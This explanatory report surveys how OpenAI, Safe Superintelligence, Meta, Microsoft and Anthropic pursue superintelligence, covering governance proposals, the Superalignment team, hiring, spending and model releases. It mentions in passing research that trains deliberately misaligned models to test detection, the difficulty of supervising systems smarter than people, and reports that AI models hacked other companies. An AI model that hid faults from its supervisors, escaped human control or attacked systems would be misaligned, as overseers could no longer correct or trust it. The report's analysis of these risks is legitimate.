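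OpenAI's founders proposed that the leading developers coordinate in one of two ways. Major governments could set up a joint project that includes many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. The yearly limit is an early version of what the industry now calls pacing. The founders gave no figure for it and did not explain how to measure capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a measure, perplexity, in November 2026.

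The new organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It could track computing power and electricity roughly as nuclear inspectors track uranium, because these physical inputs are hard to hide. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could adopt them before an international body existed. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence or audit. OpenAI put the systems of 2023 in this exempt category, so the plan would not have restricted any AI product then on sale.

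The founders also called for research into making a superintelligence safe, which they described as an unsolved problem. They gave two reasons for building one: it would make the world much better, and trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost was falling every year, the number of developers was growing, and the field was already on a path towards it. Stopping it, they said, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

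Most of these reasons concern why stopping would be difficult. The founders said little about why it would be risky, unless the risk was the surveillance regime. Their plan also needed a good deal of surveillance. An agency that can confirm that capability grew by no more than an agreed amount in a year can also confirm that it did not grow at all. Developers would have more reason to cheat under a complete stop, but inspectors would need many of the same powers in either case.

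The falling cost of training is a better argument against a permanent ban. If the price of training a given model halves every year, a run that costs $100 million today will cost about $100,000 in ten years, when thousands of organisations could afford it. A permanent ban would have to stop all of them. A yearly limit is easier to maintain, because the developers who respect it keep improving and should stay ahead of anyone who evades it on a small budget. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a year or two, because the number of organisations able to afford such a run would grow much less in that time.

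At the end of May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention a pause, and signing it did not put the companies at a competitive disadvantage.

### The Superalignment team

In July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a safety research team led by Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and they aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning it (getting it to do what people intend) by July 2027. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

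Developers then aligned models mainly by training them to produce answers that people rated highly. This stops working when people can no longer judge the answers. For example, a reviewer who can't follow a million-line program can't tell whether it contains a hidden fault. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a very large scale to work out how to align its more capable successors.

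The first such system would itself have to be trustworthy, and they described three steps towards that:

- AI systems would help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model carries over what it learned on tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
- Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- The team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

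In December 2023, the team published an experiment on the first of these steps. As a stand-in for people supervising something cleverer than themselves, it used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise the training of GPT-4. The result was encouraging. The weaker model made many mistakes, but on language tasks GPT-4 ended up performing at about the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. The experiment was easier than the real problem, though, because GPT-4's pre-training had included a great deal of human writing about such tasks. The weaker model may only have had to bring out abilities GPT-4 already had.

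The plan had a drawback for anyone worried about a race, because an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Success would therefore have brought recursive self-improvement closer. OpenAI had not promised to stop if the team failed. Sutskever and Leike wrote only that if they did not have very high confidence in their solutions, they hoped their findings would let the company and others "plan appropriately".

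In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's support. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted to prevent dangerously fast development and Altman wanted a profit-making company. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. A board that wanted to slow the company down would have faced the same threat, because the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft.

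Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year into its four-year term. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Guerreschi, in *OpenAI's disbandment of its AI alignment team*, saw the news as a sign of a reckless race to superintelligence, a common reaction among people already worried about such a race.

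The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported a few days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety, but the company published no figures at the time showing whether the team had received its share. Leike's public complaint is consistent with Kahn's report, but it is weaker evidence about the full 20%, since a team can run short of chips in some months and still receive its share over four years.

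The wording of the promise makes it harder to judge. OpenAI offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. If its capacity doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The announcement could also mean that the 20% was a total for the team to use over four years, or about 5% a year on average. So even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team could have had a small and shrinking share of the company's computing power.

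### Safe Superintelligence and commercial pressure

A month after leaving, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it intends to build a safe superintelligence without selling lesser products first. The founders planned to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of it. This amounts to one company promising to pace itself, but the founders did not explain how anyone would tell whether safety was still ahead.

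They also claimed that their business model left safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and earn a return for its investors, or whether it would cap their profits. In an online discussion of the launch, *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, one reader asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and intended to profit immensely from AGI later. The statement is compatible with that, because investors who expect an enormous return from superintelligence can accept little revenue this year and still want superintelligence built quickly.

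Two years on, the company had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Its competitor Meta tried to buy it and failed, and Gross left to join Meta's superintelligence division in July 2025, according to the business website i-SCOOP. Sutskever then became chief executive.

He also became less firm about the straight shot. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed it and how the company's model would learn from deployment. Marketing AI Institute reports that he would release the system gradually even if the company went straight to superintelligence. One argument for gradual release is safety, since people find faults in a system by using it. But a company that releases versions along the way has customers, and it also has rivals to compare itself with.

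SSI's funding has made its claim to be insulated from commercial pressure harder to maintain. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, in a deal that will give it about ten times its existing computing power, within 12 months according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia said it decided to invest after getting rare access to SSI's closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026). The public has no such access, so it can't check whether safety is ahead of capability. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding, while Globes puts the total at $7 billion. Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's money by buying its processors. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also an investor, and SSI previously trained its models on Google's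 chips. SSI therefore depends for money and hardware on companies that profit from the race, including Alphabet, a direct competitor.

In late August 2026, Globes reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The investors it listed included Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Atreides. It gave no source for the estimates, so the report is weak evidence on its own. But Gavin Baker, whose fund is Atreides, had said that Sutskever's company would launch its first language model within days. According to the same report, outside experts believed that the model could update its weights while reading a document, whereas current models' weights stay fixed after release. Some of them expected this to make the model safer. It could also make safety testing less informative, because the weights in use would soon differ from those tested. News coverage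 up to early December did not report a release.

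## Meta builds a superintelligence division, 2025 to 2026

On 30 June 2025, after Meta had failed to buy Sutskever's company, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved all of Meta's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He also named 11 researchers he had hired, mostly from OpenAI. Fifteen months later, the division released a model that came close to the top of an independent ranking.

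Meta had been falling behind its competitors before that. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did worse than expected, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading test scores for them. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version. Meta also had no reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one.

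### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg told his staff that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". He expected a new generation of models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He didn't define superintelligence, and Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that the word has no agreed formal definition.

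Zuckerberg's memo gave four reasons why Meta should succeed. Its business could pay for more computing power than smaller labs could, it had experience with products used by billions of people, it led the market for AI glasses, and its structure let it act more boldly. The last reason presumably refers to Zuckerberg's control of the company, since he holds a majority of the votes. All four are reasons to expect Meta to build and sell superintelligence, and the memo contains nothing about making it safe.

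The division combined the Llama teams, the product teams and FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, with a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the division. His company, Scale AI, prepared training data for most leading developers. In March 2025 he had co-written a paper on how states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, joined to run products and applied research.

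Zuckerberg briefly described each of the 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The last was a former Google engineer who had worked on the voice assistant of the start-up Sesame. According to Zuckerberg's descriptions, eight of the recruits had worked on reasoning models, which Meta lacked.

### The contest for researchers

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in the deal that brought in Wang, valuing Scale at about $29 billion. The money bought a stake in a working business as well as Wang's hiring. But some of that business depended on Meta's rivals, and a data supplier can learn a good deal about what its customers are training their models to do. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

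The evidence about individual pay is less clear. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Goldman called offers of that size "rumored". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received such offers and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received $100 million for signing. The New York Times later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. Meta probably offered a few people more than $100 million over several years, but there is no good evidence that it paid anyone that much just to sign.

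The offers were large enough to make OpenAI respond. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff he felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began revising its pay and preparing what it called "creative" ways to keep people, according to Goldman. In August 2025, The Verge reported special bonuses for about 1,000 OpenAI researchers and engineers, some worth millions of dollars. That December, OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before they received any shares.

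Amodei, by contrast, said in July 2025 that Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's individual offers, because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. That month, Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had been trying to buy, and to license its technology. Google had made a similar deal with another start-up, Character.AI, in 2024, so Meta's spending can't fully explain the Windsurf deal.

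Researchers have continued to move between companies. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August. Another co-founder of Thinking Machines, Andrew Tulloch, had reportedly turned down a Meta offer worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed, before joining in October 2025. By September 2026 he was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed leaving until Meta successfully launched its AI assistant.

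When researchers move between labs, a lead becomes harder to keep. A researcher who brings no code or documents still knows which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Frequent moves also make it riskier for one company to pause alone, because researchers who want to train new models may leave for a lab that is still training them.

### The "Personal Superintelligence" essay

Zuckerberg explained the aim to the public in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He envisioned everyone having a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, often through glasses that could see what they saw and hear what they heard. By contrast, he wrote, others in the industry, whom he did not name,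 wanted to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work" and leave people to live on "a dole of its output".

This contrast is about who directs the AI, and the AI's abilities could be the same in both cases. A superintelligence that could do almost any intellectual task for its owner could also do the owner's job, and an employer could buy it for that purpose. Zuckerberg didn't explain what would stop employers from doing so. Meta itself reportedly considered something similar, a restructuring that would have eliminated thousands of jobs, but dropped the plan because its AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*).

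Some critics thought the word "superintelligence" added little. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, called it a rebranding of AGI and complained that Zuckerberg's 616-word essay said almost nothing. Others saw ordinary consumer products behind the term. In the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) asked why his pitch felt so underwhelming given the spending. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly hoped for better products that would keep people's attention and sell more advertising.

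Meta's later descriptions give the second group some support. In a longer essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", and Osmonbekov (2026) noted that it would help people sleep, lift weights and bake cookies. According to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*, Wang wrote in October that his division had developed a "Personal Superintelligence Index", which measures what makes a model useful as a personal agent. A model could do well on this index by remembering its user's preferences and finishing errands, without being better than the best humans at anything.

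But the same models also write software and analyse legal documents. Dina (2026) reports in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that Meta bought the app for its superintelligence division in November 2026. Coding agents can also speed up AI research. So although Meta describes a household assistant as superintelligence, building it requires much the same research as its rivals are doing.

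### Meta's argument about concentrated power

Meta's strongest argument for its approach is about the concentration of power. In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned that a few companies or governments might control advanced AI. He wrote that most other labs build AI for institutions, so individuals would lose influence if those labs led (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). This overstates the difference, since many people use OpenAI's ChatGPT for their own purposes. Still, about 3.6 billion people use Meta's apps every day, so Meta can reach people who would never look for an AI product.

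Giving everyone access to AI doesn't necessarily give them control over it. Meta can change or switch off an assistant that runs on its servers. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* made much the same complaint.

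Spreading power also conflicts with slowing the race. If Meta catches up with the leaders, a single company is less likely to dominate, but the race has one more serious competitor, which in *Racing to the Precipice* usually raises the risk. Whether someone welcomes Meta's return to the frontier could reasonably depend on whether they fear an AI monopoly more than losing control of AI.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, is in the second group. He asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable than people, and pointed out that models including one of Meta's had recently hacked other companies. He called on governments to arrange a pause. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang himself warned in November that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control.

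Zuckerberg also defended distillation, arguing that people should be able to learn from "anything you can observe". This position suits Meta, which has been trying to catch up, but it would equally suit Meta's Chinese competitors. Allowing distillation would also shorten any lab's lead.

### Reorganisations, cuts and departures

In August 2025, less than two months after the memo, Wang divided the staff into four groups: TBD Lab for the most advanced models, FAIR for longer-term research, and one group each for products and infrastructure. In October, he cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, while TBD Lab continued to hire. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 employees remained, so about one in six people lost their jobs. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

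Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, announced his departure in November 2025. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* says he left because he didn't want to report to Wang. LeCun said he was starting a company to develop AI that learns how the physical world works. He has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, so he also disagreed with the division's main technical approach.

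Wang didn't keep control of everything in Zuckerberg's original plan. In January 2026, Zuckerberg created a separate organisation, Meta Compute, to build data centres on a much larger scale. One of its leaders, Santosh Janardhan, said in November that he would leave early in 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026). In March 2026, Meta set up an applied engineering group under Maher Saba to supply data and tests for the models. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reports that the group answers to Bosworth and has up to 50 employees per manager.

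NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports a dispute behind this change. Wang reportedly wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Bosworth and Chris Cox, another senior executive, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products people would use. People at Meta told NDTV that the new group didn't reduce Wang's role. The division still had to justify frontier research to executives whose business was advertising and consumer products.

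### The Muse models and the retreat from open weights

Llama had made Meta the best-known American advocate of open-weight AI. In 2024, Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" for AI. A year later, in "Personal Superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might release fewer open models. Meta said at the time that it would continue to produce both open and closed models.

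Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. That August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal computer, and planned to give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 while keeping its weights private. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that the Muse assistant followed in September and that Wang said Meta had delayed it for months for safety.

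Meta released its most capable models on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes two versions, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at its new Prometheus data centre. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers, but only subscribers to Meta's coding product can use the Full version. So Meta now shares the weights of a weaker model but, like its American rivals, keeps its best ones closed.

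One safety argument for keeping the weights closed is that they cannot be recalled once published. There is also a commercial argument, because Meta charges the same price for Muse Wonder as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 and would have trouble doing so if competitors could run the model themselves. But closed weights are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power.

By independent measurements, the new models brought Meta back to the frontier. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* gives Wonder Full a score of 56 on the Intelligence Index at its launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier in "the next year or so", and it took a little over 15 months. Anthropic moved well ahead again in November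 with Fable 5.2.

Meta also compared Wonder Full with an older model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks it had focused on in later training and on unfamiliar tasks. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than would be expected from its score on the familiar ones, given the older model's results on both. Meta attributes this to pre-training, which produced a more capable underlying model and so helped later training carry over to new problems. The finding needs confirmation because Meta compared only two models, both its own. If it holds generally, a pause in pre-training alone would restrict a lab more than it might seem, because reinforcement learning on an old model would produce narrower gains.

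### What the new division changed

Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 that the division would have more computing power per researcher than any other lab. Meta hasn't published figures that show whether it does. Cutting the staff from 3,600 to 3,000 raised the average by 20% if the total amount of computing power stayed the same. The small group at TBD Lab probably gained much more.

Zuckerberg also changed the reporting line, putting research, models and products, which had belonged to separate groups, under one executive who was not a scientist. He later moved some of the engineering elsewhere. FAIR, a laboratory known for sharing its work, lost much of its independence. The Information reported in October 2025 that FAIR's researchers had to go through an additional review before publishing. Hiring changed most, since Zuckerberg recruited some of the new staff personally and paid them on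 a different scale from existing staff.

Meta's goal changed less than the division's name suggests. Zuckerberg had said in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, and most of the people in the new division had worked in the company's existing AI teams. Renaming these teams didn't give them a new research method or a test for recognising superintelligence. Meta also renamed its safety framework. It was the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

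### Meta's spending

If Meta meets its forecast for 2026, its capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, will have grown about fivefold in three years.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $28 billion | |
| 2024 | $39 billion | +40% |
| 2025 | $72 billion | +84% |
| 2026 (forecast in October) | $135–145 billion | +87% to +101% |

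Only part of this spending goes to superintelligence, because Meta also uses the same data centres to select advertisements and run Facebook and Instagram. But AI explains much of the growth. Meta's first forecast for 2026, made in January, was $115–135 billion, and its current forecast starts at $135 billion. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years.

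Meta's advertising business no longer comfortably covers this spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, according to Meta (2026). That left a shortfall of $2.1 billion, compared with a surplus of $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also planned to divert investment from its virtual reality business and create a new class of shares.

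Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence would be worse. Other large companies are spending for similar reasons. An S&P Global analyst cited by Gerut expects technology companies' infrastructure spending to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, and Meta accounts for nearly a fifth of that.

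Spending on this scale makes a pause more expensive, because data centres cost money even when nobody is training new models in them. Meta would lose less than a company that only develops AI, since it could use the chips for advertising and running its existing models. It would have lost far more by agreeing to a pause in the summer of 2025, when it had begun spending to build a frontier model but didn't yet have one.

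## How OpenAI and the other labs describe the goal, 2025 to mid-2026

Meta adopted the word "superintelligence" in June 2025, about six months after OpenAI's chief executive announced that his company was starting to aim for it. By the end of that year, Microsoft had a superintelligence team and Alibaba had a superintelligence roadmap, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind preferred other words for the goal. The companies give similar reasons for pursuing it. Several claim that the technology is coming whatever they do, that they would build it more responsibly than others, and that everyone will share the benefits.

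### OpenAI looks beyond AGI

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He didn't define that sense, but he expected superintelligence to speed up science and so make people richer, and he concluded that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company". He wrote that great care was needed but didn't name a particular danger. Rumours then spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret, and two weeks after the essay Altman told his followers to expect less (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

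Altman had already begun to play down AGI. In December 2024 he guessed, in remarks quoted by Time, that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. The word was also legally awkward, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. A casual claim to have built it could have been worth billions of dollars. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) called AGI a "weakly defined term" and explained in a footnote that his use of it didn't affect the contract.

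In that essay he also made an economic case for spending more. A model's intelligence, he wrote, is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further step of intelligence takes ten times the resources. He also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that each step is worth far more to society than the one before. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The argument depends heavily on the rising value of each step, because otherwise investors would be spending ten times as much each time for a similar gain. He gave price data for the falling cost but no measurements of the rising value. If he is right about the logarithm, a limit on resources would slow progress a good deal, at least until researchers found more efficient methods.

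In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, and that the takeoff had started. He said AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he considered a larval form of recursive self-improvement, and that its revenue was paying for more data centres. He expected systems with original insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would adapt.

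Altman suggested solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any company or country. Taken literally, this order supports waiting, but he didn't say whether a lab should build superintelligence before it had solved alignment, or who would judge that it had.

The blogger thezvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that he was reassuring people about something that would go badly by default. The newsletter Faster, Please!, which was more sympathetic, also noted in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman's title makes superintelligence sound manageable, even mundane. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) sums up his thesis as "AI is all upside", which isn't quite fair, because Altman did warn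 that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

### Dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, Altman said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather set a target with a date than look for a definition that would satisfy everyone, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* adds that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure.

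A target with a deadline is easier to check than a vague term. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its first target, a "research intern". It used the term to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Nine days after presenting these targets, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It thought safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. An autonomous AI researcher is much of what recursive self-improvement requires, so OpenAI had set a date for building the kind of system that, by its own account, might justify a general slowdown.

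OpenAI also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This condition leaves open whether a lab may train such a system or let its own researchers use it. The company wanted frontier labs to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to take less care for fear of being overtaken. It asked for little new regulation of AI with 2025-level capabilities. If superintelligence arrived too fast for society to adapt, it expected ordinary regulation to achieve little and wanted governments to coordinate directly. It did not say how to tell when that situation had begun.

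### Who would hold the power

In April 2026, OpenAI published policy proposals for what it called a transition toward superintelligence. The news site gentic.news, in *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint*, quotes their definition of superintelligence as AI systems that outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI". This standard is demanding, and it rises as people's AI tools improve. The proposals included a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour working week. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents them as a start, on the grounds that small policy changes won't be enough.

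Later that month, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that future power could be held either by a handful of companies that control superintelligence or by people in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wanted the latter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the principles with the company's 2018 charter and finds that they contain less about AGI and more about power.

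As with Meta's plan, though, access would not give people control. Altman's alternative to concentration was for as many people as possible to have AGI. The Decoder points out that he did not call for a variety of competing providers, and under his proposal, everyone could get it from OpenAI. He wrote that key decisions should go through democratic processes and not only through labs, but he described no process by which the public could overrule OpenAI.

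Under "resilience", Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That sounds like a joint pause, though he didn't name a problem or threshold that would trigger one. Under "adaptability", he said OpenAI might sometimes have to limit users' freedom in order to make society more resilient.

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) rejected automating everything as "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They wrote that people should decide what is worth doing and AI should help them do it. They set three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, which is close to Meta's personal superintelligence. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, because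 the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". OpenAI's founders had proposed an international body in 2023, with a yearly limit on capability growth.

The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interpreted this as a retreat from the goal of a fully autonomous researcher. The wording had changed, and Altman and Pachocki now believed that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. But the automated researcher was still the first of their three goals, and in September OpenAI repeated the March 2028 target, this time with human supervision. The company seems to have changed how much oversight it promises more than what it plans to build.

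The April definition makes it harder to keep the promise that people and AI will work in tandem. If a system outperforms even the smartest people who have AI to help them, a human partner may slow its research and contribute little. OpenAI would then have to keep people involved for the sake of control and accept slower research, while its competitors decided whether to do the same.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

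Microsoft announced its MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chief AI scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other leading researchers moved to the new work, and that the company intended to catch up with its many competitors.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes clear limits on what Suleyman could do from his arrival in March 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated the deal in late October 2025, and Suleyman announced the team little more than a week later.

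Microsoft is a rare case of a very large company accepting a ban on building AGI. It was well compensated. It could sell products based on OpenAI's models, and its $13 billion investment was worth $135 billion after OpenAI restructured, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Pursues AI Superintelligence Separate from OpenAI* (2025). So a company may agree not to compete if it gets a share of what the winner earns. But the arrangement didn't slow AI development as a whole, because OpenAI did the work with Microsoft's money.

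In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguished AGI, which would match people at all tasks, from superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he described the superintelligence he wanted as "controllable, aligned" and in people's service. He ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" (quoted in Roth, 2025, *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible*). He wanted AI that was "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" (also quoted in Allen, 2025, *Mustafa Suleyman Outlines Microsoft’s Vision for Human-Centered Superintelligence*).

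Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", but in the same answer he said he wanted to keep accelerating. He didn't quantify the limits, so outsiders can't tell how much autonomy would be too much.

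The limits might mean more if Microsoft built specialised systems. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft hopes for advances in medicine and materials science. An AI that was superhuman only at medicine would be safer in many ways than a general one, but it wouldn't be superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If Microsoft accepts less capability while others don't, it is less likely to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so Microsoft's restraint would help mainly if the leading labs copied it.

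### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's usual term is "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he disliked "AGI" because it was imprecise and had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He used "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do with a computer. A lab could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Anthropic is therefore aiming at something well above AGI as most people use the term and close to superintelligence, though it avoids that more alarming word.

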